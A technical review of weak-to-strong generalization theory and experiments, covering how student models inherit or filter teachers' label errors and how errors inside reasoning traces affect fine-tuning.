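Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a somewhat broader result. Their measure is the misfit, the average squared difference between the trained student and the teacher's labels. If the student can represent the truth, and any blend of two functions available to it is also available (the set is convex), then

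$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. The trained student is the point in the convex set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is also in the set. The angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is therefore at least a right angle, so the teacher's error (its squared distance from the truth) is at least the student's error plus the misfit (the squared distance between teacher and student). For a linear student, the angle is exactly a right angle, so the two sides are equal and the misfit is ‖*e*_out‖². In that case, a teacher with an error of 5 and a misfit of 2 produces a student with an error of 3.

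In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain was close to the misfit, both on artificial data and on three datasets of molecular properties such as solubility. But this depended heavily on the student being able to represent the truth. When the researchers cut the pretraining data to five tasks of 250 examples each, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one, and the misfit instead matched the accuracy the student lost. A student that disagrees with its teacher may therefore be filtering out errors or failing to learn.

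*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) obtains a result similar to the squared-error one for classification with the cross-entropy loss, the kind of loss used in fine-tuning. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the student's error can't fall below the teacher's by more than a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training aims to reduce that disagreement, so the better it succeeds, the less room the student has to improve on its teacher.

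Li and Cai extend the linear account to several teachers, whose labels the developer blends with weights *w*ⱼ that sum to 1. Let Γ_in be the table of average products of the teachers' inherited errors, one entry for each pair of teachers, and Γ_out the same table for the filtered errors. Then

$$\text{student's error} = A + w^{\top}\Gamma_{\text{in}}\,w, \qquad \text{gain over the blend} = w^{\top}\Gamma_{\text{out}}\,w - A$$

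In their example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5, made up of two components of size 4 and 1, and *A* is 2. If the student can represent only the small component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is 2 lower than the teachers' error. If it can represent only the large one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is 1 higher.

The most accurate teacher therefore doesn't always produce the best student. Suppose one teacher has an error of 1, all of which the student can represent, and another has an error of 9.1, of which the student can represent only 0.1. The second teacher produces the better student despite being far less accurate.

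The theory also implies that the more functions a student can represent, the less it filters out the teacher's errors. A student that can represent everything its teacher does will copy the teacher perfectly, including its errors. Greater capability helps only if the student's features represent the truth well but not the teacher's errors.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a familiar error of this kind. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can rely on the background. In their theoretical model, the student's features separate animal from background better than the teacher's do. The teacher learns from labelled photographs, some of which have an unusual background, and then labels new photographs for the student. If the share of unusual backgrounds is the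 same in both sets, the student beats the teacher once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Experiments with real image classifiers supported the theory.

### What a few clean labels add

Teachers' labels can't reveal an error that all the teachers share, so a developer also needs some clean labels, which are true answers from another source. Li and Cai calculate how many are needed only to choose how to weight the teachers. With *m* teachers, the clean labels have to determine at most *m* − 1 numbers, however many features the student has. The expected loss from choosing slightly wrong weights is proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean labels. Simulations agreed closely with this, and the loss doubled whenever the number of unknowns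 doubled. Combining weak teachers with a few clean labels can also do better than any method that uses the clean labels alone, provided the clean labels are few relative to the complexity of the task and some blend of the teachers comes close to the truth.

This remedy has two limits. If all the teachers make the same error and the student can represent it, every blend contains that error, and the developer has to correct the student directly. Clean labels drawn at random may also miss the questions that matter. If a misleading kind of question makes up 1% of the total, a random sample of 100 clean labels has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

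The linear account leaves out most of what happens in a language model. It assumes squared error and a fixed set of features, but ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, so a student could in principle learn to represent an error that it would have filtered out at the start. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. In one constructed set of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. The experiments don't show how often real teachers make structured errors.

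### Strong students of weak teachers

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI put the question to language models directly. The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. The team fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same larger model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

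$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
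| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest teachers; over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Falls |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred | About 10%; almost never over 20% | Stays low |

Students nearly always do better than their teachers, but some of the large chess models did worse after fine-tuning on a much weaker teacher's moves than they had without any fine-tuning.

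Performance on the language tasks may also have been too easy to recover, because the large models had probably met similar questions, with good answers, in pretraining. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet, to label pictures, then trained a simple linear classifier on those labels, using features from a much better model that had never seen a class label. The classifier reached 64.2% accuracy, against 74.9% when trained on true labels, so it recovered about 40% of the gap without help from labels in pretraining.

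The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On every task, student and teacher often agreed on more questions than the teacher got right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. But larger students agreed with their teachers less than smaller ones did, and the drop was largest on questions the teachers got wrong. The linear theory suggests the opposite for a student that can represent more.

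On the yes-or-no tasks, part of the fall may only mean that larger students knew more to begin with. But overall agreement also fell in chess, where there are many wrong moves to choose from. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least when fine-tuning is short.

When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell well before the student had seen all the data once. On the preference task, students trained for a single pass, so they can't have been memorising examples by repetition. They were learning patterns in the teacher's errors that carried over to new questions.

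### Remedies that worked, and several that did not

Stopping training early helped, as it should if the student learns the task before it learns the teacher's errors. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the best moment raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points on the language tasks and by about 5 points on preferences. But Burns and colleagues found the best moment by checking against true labels, which a developer in this position wouldn't have. When they chose the moment by agreement with the teacher's labels instead, they got only about a third of the benefit on the language tasks.

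The most successful remedy was an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for trusting itself:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, *f* is the student's probability of "yes", *f*_w is the teacher's, and *f̂* is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore trains towards a mixture of the teacher's answer and its own rounded answer. If the teacher puts "yes" at 0.3 and the student leans clearly towards "yes", then with α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student moves away from its teacher.

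With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced the student's agreement with the teacher mainly on questions the teacher got wrong, and it cut the advantage of stopping training at the ideal time from 15 points to about 5. For smaller students it was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, which makes sense because the extra term strengthens the student's existing leanings, whether right or wrong. The rounding threshold also depends on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", which has no obvious equivalent for a worked solution.

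Other remedies helped on one task and not on the rest:

- **Intermediate models.** A small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still. This improved chess, helped little on the language tasks and did nothing for preferences.
- **Extra language-model training.** The student first trained on the text of the chatbot replies, without the ratings. This added 10 to 20 points on preferences, and together with perfectly timed stopping it brought the share recovered to between 30% and 40%.

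Burns and colleagues tried several standard treatments for noisy labels, including a noise-resistant loss, stronger regularisation and adding random noise to the teacher's labels, but none of these gave a real improvement. Keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Liu and colleagues had more success with image models by using the student's confidence instead. They trained the student on the teacher's labels, then retrained it with the same noise-resistant loss on the examples it was most confident about. This gave consistent gains across ten pairs of models when the mix of backgrounds differed between teacher and student.

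In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues used true labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the internal activations of their language models. It averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models first fine-tuned on a weak teacher's labels. Full fine-tuning on true labels gave 82%. Although the classifier needed true labels, the results suggest that training on flawed labels made the right answer easier to extract from the activations, even where the model's own output followed the teacher.

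### Equal error rates, unequal students

An appendix to the paper separates the effect of the errors' structure from the effect of their number. In its first experiment, the students are linear classifiers on a language model's features, and the questions come from SciQ, a science dataset. Each teacher uses at most the first few hundred features and its student uses more, so the student can reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. The teachers trained on 10,000 examples and then labelled another 13,000.

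With these labels, the students hardly improved on their teachers and agreed with them on far more questions than the teachers answered correctly. Burns and colleagues then replaced the labels with true ones and randomly flipped enough of them to match the teachers' error rate. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels from the teacher with 300 features. The student recovered roughly that teacher's accuracy but did not exceed it, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

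The next experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on several of the language datasets. The team again started from true labels and flipped just enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak teacher. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random;
- on the longest questions;
- on the shortest questions;
- where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident;
- where that model was most confidently right.

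The labels were equally accurate in each case, but the students differed enormously. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training. Students trained by a real weak teacher typically improved at first and then began to pick up its errors. When the errors followed a very simple rule, falling on the longest questions, students picked them up much sooner. In general, students turned out better when the errors were harder to imitate, though the confidence loss could help even when they were easy to imitate.

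In the last experiment, the team added a sentence to every question in which someone gives the teacher's answer as their own opinion and asks what the model thinks. The student could then imitate the teacher just by repeating that answer. The average share of the gap that the student recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, although a few tasks still showed a worthwhile gain.

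This bears on what Burns and colleagues saw as the main weakness of their own set-up. Their large models had never practised predicting what small models get wrong. Future models will have read an immense amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a human would answer, including the mistakes. Human errors could then be as easy to copy as the opinion appended to the question, and the encouraging results with small teachers would be too optimistic. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), on training stronger models with weaker models' attempts at tasks, repeats the warning for that setting. (Whether human overseers do err in such predictable ways is a separate matter, and so is how far these experiments speak to it.)

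### From labels to written reasoning

Nearly all of these experiments used a single label per question. Generated text conveys several things at once, and a student might do well to keep only some of them. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, had a small model, Falcon-7B, answer questions in the style of a pirate, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the results. Falcon got the style right but many facts wrong. For example, it said that John Wayne, rather than Paul Newman, played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. After training, GPT-3.5 talked like a pirate too. But when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it said it would provide some but listed none, though it had answered easily before training.

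Somerstep and colleagues also prove that under plain fine-tuning, the student either stays close to its original behaviour and doesn't pick up the style, or moves close to the labels and picks up the mistakes. The theorem is weaker evidence about systematic errors than this suggests, because it models errors as random noise. It also assumes that the student fits each training question separately, whereas a real student pools similar questions and so can average the noise away.

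Their remedy is to show the strong model a few of the weak model's answers as examples, have it answer the training questions afresh, and fine-tune it on its own new answers. The strong model takes the style from the examples but supplies the facts itself, so in their illustration the new answer restores Paul Newman to his part. This filters out the errors that the strong model doesn't share.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest replication on long mathematical reasoning. The teachers were small Qwen models already trained with reinforcement learning to write long solutions. Each teacher wrote one trace per problem, and larger Qwen models then trained on all the traces, only those with right conclusions, or only those with wrong ones. The scores below are average percentages over four mathematics tests and one science test.

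| Student and teacher (billions of parameters) | Teacher | Student before training | After all traces | After right-ending traces | After wrong-ending traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1.5 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14 and 7 | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 32 and 14 | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Every student improved greatly, even when trained only on traces with wrong conclusions. But the results were mixed when compared with the teachers'. The 14-billion-parameter student trained on all the traces only matched its smaller teacher.

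Some of the improvement must also come from learning the answer format. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 14% on the science test, which has four options per question. Guessing would give 25%, so the model evidently often failed to give a usable answer.

Training on all the traces of a still weaker teacher, with half a billion parameters, lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score on the MATH test from 60.2% to 52.0%. The teacher scored 32.2%. Training only on the teacher's traces that ended in right answers raised the student's score to 69.2%. The traces that ended in wrong answers seem to have done harm, though the filtered set also contains fewer problems and presumably easier ones. Without a count of how often the student's wrong answers matched the teacher's, it's unclear whether the student inherited the teacher's particular mistakes or just became more error-prone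 in general.

A different kind of training provides a little evidence on matching answers. *SwS* (2025) describes a system that writes new practice problems in a model's weak areas and has a generally weaker teacher supply the reference answers. The student attempts each problem before any training on it, and the system discards those where it hardly ever reaches the reference answer. The student rarely reached the teacher's wrong answers by itself, so this filter removed most problems with wrong reference answers, along with those that were too hard, and the student improved. The filter depends on teacher and student making different mistakes. If both multiply overlapping choices, both will answer 12, the problem will stay in the training set, and the student will be rewarded for the error.

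## Errors inside a chain of steps

Unlike a label, which is either right or wrong, a trace can contain one mistake and ninety-nine good steps. The theory of label noise therefore has to be applied to each step as well as to the conclusion.

### Most steps right, most conclusions wrong

If a teacher gets 1% of steps wrong, independently each time, the chance that a 100-step trace contains no mistakes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If any mistake makes the final answer wrong, about 63% of the demonstrations reach a wrong answer, even though 99% of the steps are right. At 500 steps, fewer than 1% of the demonstrations reach the correct answer.

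On some tasks mistakes can cancel. Take a running parity, where the teacher reads a list of 0s and 1s and writes after each one whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A mistake flips the current value and all the later ones, and a second mistake flips them back, so the conclusion is wrong only if the number of mistakes is odd. With an error rate of η per step and *k* steps, the probability of a wrong conclusion is

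$$\eta_{\text{final}} = \tfrac12\left(1-(1-2\eta)^k\right)$$

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate per step, 43% of traces end incorrectly. The other 57% end correctly, including about 20% of all traces that do so only because their mistakes happened to cancel.

A student that saw only these conclusions would need about 57 times as many examples as with clean labels, according to the earlier formula, 1/(1 − 2η)², with an error rate η of 43%. With 500 steps, the factor is about 600 million. For a single step with a 1% error rate, the factor is 1.04, however long the trace is.

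### Steps that follow a mistake

The 1% figure holds only if we judge each step by the text before it. On average, about 29% of the values in a 100-step trace differ from the true parity, because after one mistake the running parity stays wrong until a second mistake corrects it.

The fine-tuning loss uses the first standard, because it scores each token given the earlier text of the demonstration, including any mistakes. If a trace changes from "odd" to "even" when the next digit is 1, the student gets a valid lesson in parity, even if "odd" was a mistake. The final addition in the course-question trace that ends in 15 is a valid lesson for the same reason.

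If the teacher's mistakes are random, the right next step is the most common continuation of any given line. A student that always takes the most probable next step could therefore carry out all 100 steps correctly, even though most of its demonstrations reached wrong conclusions. If it sampled at a temperature of 1 instead, it would make mistakes as often as its teacher.

By this reasoning, a propagating error should do less harm than a local one. Suppose a trace keeps a running total that starts at 4, then adds 5, then adds 3. A propagating error might give totals of 4, 7, 10, where only the step from 4 to 7 is wrong. A local error might give 4, 7, 12, where the step from 7 to 12 is also wrong, at least for a student that uses only the latest total.

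But the argument holds only if the wrong intermediate result appears in the text. If the teacher forgets a carry and writes only the final sum, the sum doesn't follow from anything the student can read. The mistakes also have to be random given the text, since the student would learn a systematic wrong step just as it learns a systematic wrong label.

Some mistakes don't belong to any one step. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) had annotators check traces in which a model wrote its reasoning as a series of small program-like steps. They found "non-local errors" in 22% of the incorrect traces, and the paper attributes these errors to difficulty putting the steps in the right order. The course-question trace that ends in 12 is similar, because its arithmetic is all correct but its plan is wrong. Judging each step by the text before it would miss such a mistake.

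A developer who knows which step is wrong can also leave it in the text but exclude it from the loss, so that the student trains only on what follows. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this with planted mistakes, each followed by a correction, but the training failed to elicit self-correction.

### What a correct trace is worth

Most of the formal theory assumes traces without errors. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, consider an unknown rule that reads a text and produces the next token. Applying the rule *T* times gives a trace, whose last token is the answer. The student learns from either the answers alone or the whole traces, and is scored only on its answers to new questions.

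The number of examples needed to learn from answers alone can grow in proportion to *T*, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the set of possible rules, but it doesn't grow with *T* if the examples are whole traces. The proof assumes that every trace comes from the same rule and contains no errors. It also assumes that the set of rules has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns of answers the rules can produce.

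Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure what each trace contributes. For two candidate procedures *h*₁ and *h*₂, they define

$$I(h_1,h_2) = -\log \Pr\left[\,h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ give the same trace and the same answer}\,\right]$$

Suppose a wrong procedure gives the wrong answer to only 1% of questions, but its trace differs from the correct one on half of them. If the examples show only answers, the wrong procedure fits all *m* of them with probability 0.99ᵐ, which falls to one in a thousand after about 690 examples. If they also show traces, the probability is 0.5ᵐ, and ten examples are enough.

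The quantity that gives the paper its name, *I*(ε), is the smallest value of *I* between the true procedure and any candidate that answers more than a share ε of questions wrongly. If there are |*H*| candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate that fits

$$m = \frac{\log |H| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples has an error of at most ε. The proof takes a few lines. A bad candidate fits all *m* examples with probability at most e^(−*m·I*(ε)), and adding this up over all candidates gives at most δ. Since *I*(ε) is never smaller than ε, error-free traces can't make learning slower in this setting. In a simulation with small state machines that read strings of ten symbols, the formula implied that a trace was worth about 600 bare answers, and the measured gain was between 100 and 1,000.

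### Noise in the trace

To account for the mistakes human annotators often make when writing out reasoning, Altabaa and colleagues pass the correct trace and answer through a noisy channel before the student sees them. The channel's capacity factor, *C*_Q, measures how well the noisy output still distinguishes one correct trace from another. It is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are) between the output distributions for any two inputs.

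They then prove that learning fails if the number of examples is at most

$$m = \frac{\log M(\varepsilon)}{2\left(C_Q\,\bar I + \log 2\right)}$$

*M*(ε) is the number of candidates one can pick so that any two disagree on at least a fraction ε of answers, and *Ī* is the largest average information between pairs of candidates. With so few examples, every learning method has, for some true procedure, at least a 50% chance of an error of ε/2 or more.

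Noise therefore scales down the information in each trace. For a single yes-or-no step that flips with probability η, the capacity factor is

$$C_Q = (1-2\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

which is 0.34 at η = 0.3 and 0.02 at η = 0.45. Near one half it is roughly 2(1 − 2η)², so the cost in data is the familiar one from noisy labels. If every step flips independently, the contributions add up, and a trace of 100 steps has 100 times the capacity factor of one step.

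This is a lower bound, so it can show that learning must fail but can't guarantee that it will succeed. It is also weak under heavy noise. When *C*_Q is zero, the examples contain no information, so no number of them would be enough, but the formula still gives a finite number because of the log 2. The channel adds noise only after the trace is finished, so it models copying errors better than mistakes that later steps build on.

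Traces can even do harm when they conflict with the answers. In an example from the same paper, one candidate gets every answer right, but no candidate reproduces any of the traces. A student that picks the candidate with the fewest mismatched traces learns nothing, because every candidate mismatches all of them. A student that ignored the traces would find the right candidate. This result depends on counting a trace as mismatched if any part of it differs. By that measure, a perfect procedure would mismatch 63% of the 100-step traces from a teacher that errs on 1% of steps. Fine-tuning is less affected by isolated errors because it scores every token separately.

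Errors in the steps seem to matter more than errors in the conclusion. In the simplified setting that *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) analyses, random noise in the final label had a negligible effect on the predictions, while noise in the earlier steps raised the loss significantly.

### Recovering a hidden parity from faulty traces

In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) prove that the skill can be recovered in one case where errors propagate. Each question consists of *d* random bits, and the answer is the parity of *k* of them. The student has to find out which *k*. Each trace adds those *k* bits one at a time and records the parity so far. At each step the recorded value flips with probability η, and any flip carries over to the next step.

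Learning this from answers alone is famously hard when they are noisy. If the noise rate is fixed, the best known method takes time that grows almost exponentially with *d*. Without noise it is easy, because the answers form a system of linear equations. Here the final answers are also extremely noisy. With 100 hidden bits and η = 1/4, an answer is wrong with probability 1/2 − 1/2¹⁰¹, so it is effectively random.

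The solution is to look at changes from one step to the next. Suppose the hidden bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, so the correct running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1. If the second step goes wrong, the trace becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and three of the four values are wrong, including the conclusion. A change between neighbouring values should mean that the new bit is 1, and no change should mean that it is 0. Recovering the bits from the faulty trace this way gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is wrong only in the second place. Comparing neighbouring values cancels the error carried over from earlier steps and leaves only the new error from each step.

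The algorithm adds up these changes within each trace and correlates the total with every input bit. On average the correlation is 1 − 2η for a hidden bit and zero for any other, so the *k* bits with the highest scores are the hidden ones. Joshi and colleagues prove that this finds exactly the right bits with probability at least 1 − δ, in a practical amount of time, once the number of traces reaches a constant multiple of

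$$\frac{k}{(1-2\eta)^2}\,\log\frac{d}{\delta}$$

At η = 1/4, the formula gives only four times its value without noise. The result holds even if an adversary who has seen all the questions chooses a different order of the hidden bits for every trace.

If every trace uses the same order, about log(*d*/δ) traces are enough for any fixed noise rate below one half. If the order is random, the number needed grows almost in proportion to *k*, even when no trace contains a mistake. For large *k*, a learner therefore needs fewer traces from one consistent teacher who gets a quarter of the steps wrong than from a group of faultless teachers who use different orders. The paper's main theorems show that such differences in style among correct traces can make learning infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

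This is the conditioning argument in its purest form, but it relies on favorable assumptions. Errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and the trace shows every intermediate value. The method is also built for this one problem and is given the value of *k* in advance. The researchers trained small transformers on parities of 100 bits, and these learned to answer perfectly whether the traces used one order or many. But those traces had no errors, so the experiments don't show whether ordinary next-token training would find the same solution in faulty traces.

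### Arithmetic with planted errors

Havrilla and Iyer (2024) studied this question in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*. They built a tool called TInt ("traced integer") that does calculations on whole numbers and records each change in a variable as a line of text. For 5 + 6, the trace lists the two digits, their sum of 11, the carry of 1 and so on until the answer. TInt can also hide parts of the calculation and add errors, either while the calculation runs or after it finishes.

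The student was Pythia-410m, a very small open language model with 410 million parameters. It trained for ten passes on 20,000 examples and then answered 1,000 new questions of the same kind. With clean traces, it added numbers of up to ten digits perfectly and found the median of up to ten numbers 97% of the time. Without traces, it scored 97% on addition but only 31% on medians.

Havrilla and Iyer added "static" noise to finished traces, so the errors stayed local. With "dynamic" noise, the calculation continued from the wrong number, so the errors propagated. They never altered the question. The results below are for training sets in which every trace was noisy.

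| Noise | How it works | Addition | Median of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, digits | Each digit of the finished trace changes at random with a set probability | Perfect with 70% of digits changed; no correct answers at 90% | Almost unaffected at 25%; falls at higher rates |
| Static, lines | Each line of the finished trace disappears with a set probability | Falls to 60% when three quarters of lines are missing; recovers to 91% when all are | Similar, but more sensitive |
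| Dynamic | Each new number gets wrong digits with a set probability, and the calculation goes on from there | No correct answers above 50% | Unreliable at halving a number above 30% |

The student learned to add without a mistake from traces with 70% of their digits changed, even though nearly all the longer traces ended in a wrong answer. At that noise level, a ten-digit sum at the end of a trace is intact about six times in a million. The student must have answered with something close to greedy decoding, since sampling would have reproduced the noise. If some clean traces remained in the training set, even 90% noise in the others did no harm.

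The 90% limit for random errors among ten labels explains most of this, if a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine. In a finer series of runs, the collapse began at around 75%, somewhat below that limit, presumably because the earlier digits the student relies on are noisy too.

Students trained on answers alone did much worse. As the share of noisy examples rose from none to all, their accuracy on addition fell in a straight line to zero, and the amount of noise in each example made little difference. Averaging should have prevented this, because the right digits were still the most common when half the examples were clean. The students may have memorised the noise, since the version without traces trained for 100 passes over the data in the clean comparison. Nakkiran and Bansal's image network reproduced wrong labels in proportion to their frequency, so its accuracy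 would also fall in a straight line.

Tasks were more fragile when they required more calculation that the trace left out. In the median task, most failures came on lists of even length, where the student has to average the two middle numbers. It could still sort a list and, if the length was odd, copy out the middle number. In multiplication and division, it often made mistakes in the additions and subtractions that the trace didn't spell out.

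Propagating errors did far more damage than local ones. Havrilla and Iyer report that even low levels of propagating errors kept the student from learning the correct procedure, and they advise developers to filter out traces with these errors before those with local errors. They also found propagating errors more harmful when they put six noisy examples in a prompt for GPT-4 instead of training on them, although even local digit noise did harm in that setting.

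### Why propagating errors did more harm

This is the opposite of what the conditioning argument implies. Part of the difficulty is that the two noise rates are measured differently, one per digit and the other per new number. If an addition creates five numbers for each of ten columns, a 10% rate of dynamic noise leaves only one trace in 200 without an error. But 70% digit noise also leaves hardly any long traces intact, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

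Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the student withstands errors by using several earlier steps. If one line of a solution is wrong but the rest continue from the true values, the student can still predict what comes next from the question and the other lines, and can learn to discount the wrong one. After a propagating error, every later line departs from the true calculation, so the student can no longer use the question as a check. This explains very well why local noise was so harmless. It explains the damage from propagating noise less convincingly, because the researchers designed the traces so that each line kept the information needed for the next one nearby, and the latest lines should therefore have been enough to predict what followed.

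The wrong transitions at the errors themselves could also explain the damage. At a rate of 50%, half of all new numbers don't follow from the text before them. Averaging should cancel these errors too if the wrong digits are random, but it is less effective against errors in numbers that the trace doesn't show. TInt hides comparisons and other small operations by default, and it hides the additions inside a multiplication. If the noise also reached those hidden numbers, the trace would contain results with no visible cause. A wrong number can also change which operation comes next, for instance by sending a sort down the wrong branch. That would fit the heavy damage to median finding, although digit noise also hurt that task more than addition.

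Propagating errors also made some traces much longer, as Havrilla and Iyer point out, and the student's context window held only 2,048 tokens. The irregularity of the traces may itself be harmful. Deleting three quarters of the lines hurt addition more than deleting all of them, apparently because the remaining traces took so many forms. Joshi and colleagues found a similar harm when correct parity traces came in different orders. Dynamic noise could have done much of its damage this way, without teaching any particular wrong step.

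Finally, accuracy on whole problems exaggerates small differences in accuracy per step. A student that gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time solves only 36% of problems, so its score can collapse even though it has learned most of the procedure. The conditioning argument is about what a student learns from each step, and it doesn't guarantee that the student can continue reliably from its own output. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) shows how a student can fail to do so even when trained on clean traces. The paper's simplified model learns to imitate the steps of an optimisation method and then has to run for longer than its demonstrations did. Depending on the training data, its small errors may stay bounded, add up from step to step, or grow exponentially as each step magnifies the error from the one before.

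An experiment to separate these explanations would have to plant propagating errors in traces that show every intermediate value and all have the same length, then check each step the student writes against the previous one. Parity traces meet both conditions, and the theorem guarantees that the information is there. The test should include problems longer than those in training, because *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that students trained on traces swapped between problems did well within the training range and failed beyond it.

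The kind of error that occurs in practice also matters. Havrilla and Iyer expect traces written by language models to contain mostly local errors, because the models tend to understand the overall solution and make mistakes in the details. But the annotators for *Watch Your Steps* marked only the first local error in each trace because errors in such reasoning often cascade, as one would expect when a program bases each token on its own earlier text. Ordinary wrong-ending traces may therefore contain many propagating errors, though surely not in half of their numbers. The students that Yuan and colleagues trained only on wrong-ending traces still improved. Some of that gain came from learning the answer format, but propagating errors are probably less destructive in ordinary mathematical prose than in these lists of digits.

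## Experiments with model-written traces that end in wrong answers

Randomly changed digits are a poor guide to the mistakes a language model makes when trying to solve a problem. Several teams have trained student models on a teacher's real attempts that ended in wrong answers, and compared them with students trained on the same teacher's correct attempts. The results range from almost no difference to a collapse in performance.

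### One teacher's successes and failures

Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. An automatic checker accepted 22,222 of the final answers and rejected the other 25,778. They then trained one copy of each student model on the traces with accepted answers and another on the traces with rejected answers. The table gives average percentage scores across five mathematics tests, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

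| Student | Before training | After right-ending traces | After wrong-ending traces | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

These figures are for the standard loss. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a loss that uses −*p* in place of −log *p*, which puts less weight on tokens to which the student assigns low probability. Averaged over both losses, students trained on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of the other students and kept 94.7% of the gain. The average obscures a larger loss for Llama, the only student from outside the teacher's family, which lost a fifth of its gain under the standard loss but only about 5% under the other. With only one such student, it's impossible to say whether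 the difference was due to the model family.

The result held when the team varied the set-up. With Gemma 3 12B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B scored 38.5% after training on traces that ended in right answers and 38.4% after training on traces that ended in wrong ones. With much longer traces from the original teacher's "thinking" mode, the scores were 46.5% and 44.4%, respectively. On AIME 2026, a competition more recent than any of the four student models, the students' average score rose from 1.3% to 5.5% with right answers and 5.6% with wrong ones.

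Averaging over conclusions can't explain this, because the checker had removed the right conclusions from the rejected set, so no training problem was ever labeled with its correct answer. Anything these students learned came from the steps, the habits or the format.

The students also don't seem to have copied their teacher's slips. Suppose a typical wrong trace has 30 steps, one of them a random slip. A student that slipped at the same rate would complete 30 steps without a slip only (29/30)³⁰ = 36% of the time. Yu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, where slips should appear at their full frequency, so this student should have scored roughly a third as high as the other student. Either the training left the student's own way of calculating mostly unchanged, or the teacher's mistakes were specific to particular hard problems and the tests had none like them.

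### Skills the students already had

Much of the gain came from abilities the students already had. Before training, Qwen3-4B was right on 19.1% of single attempts, but it solved 62.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training raised single-attempt accuracy to about 43% and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts only to about 70%, whichever kind of trace the model trained on.

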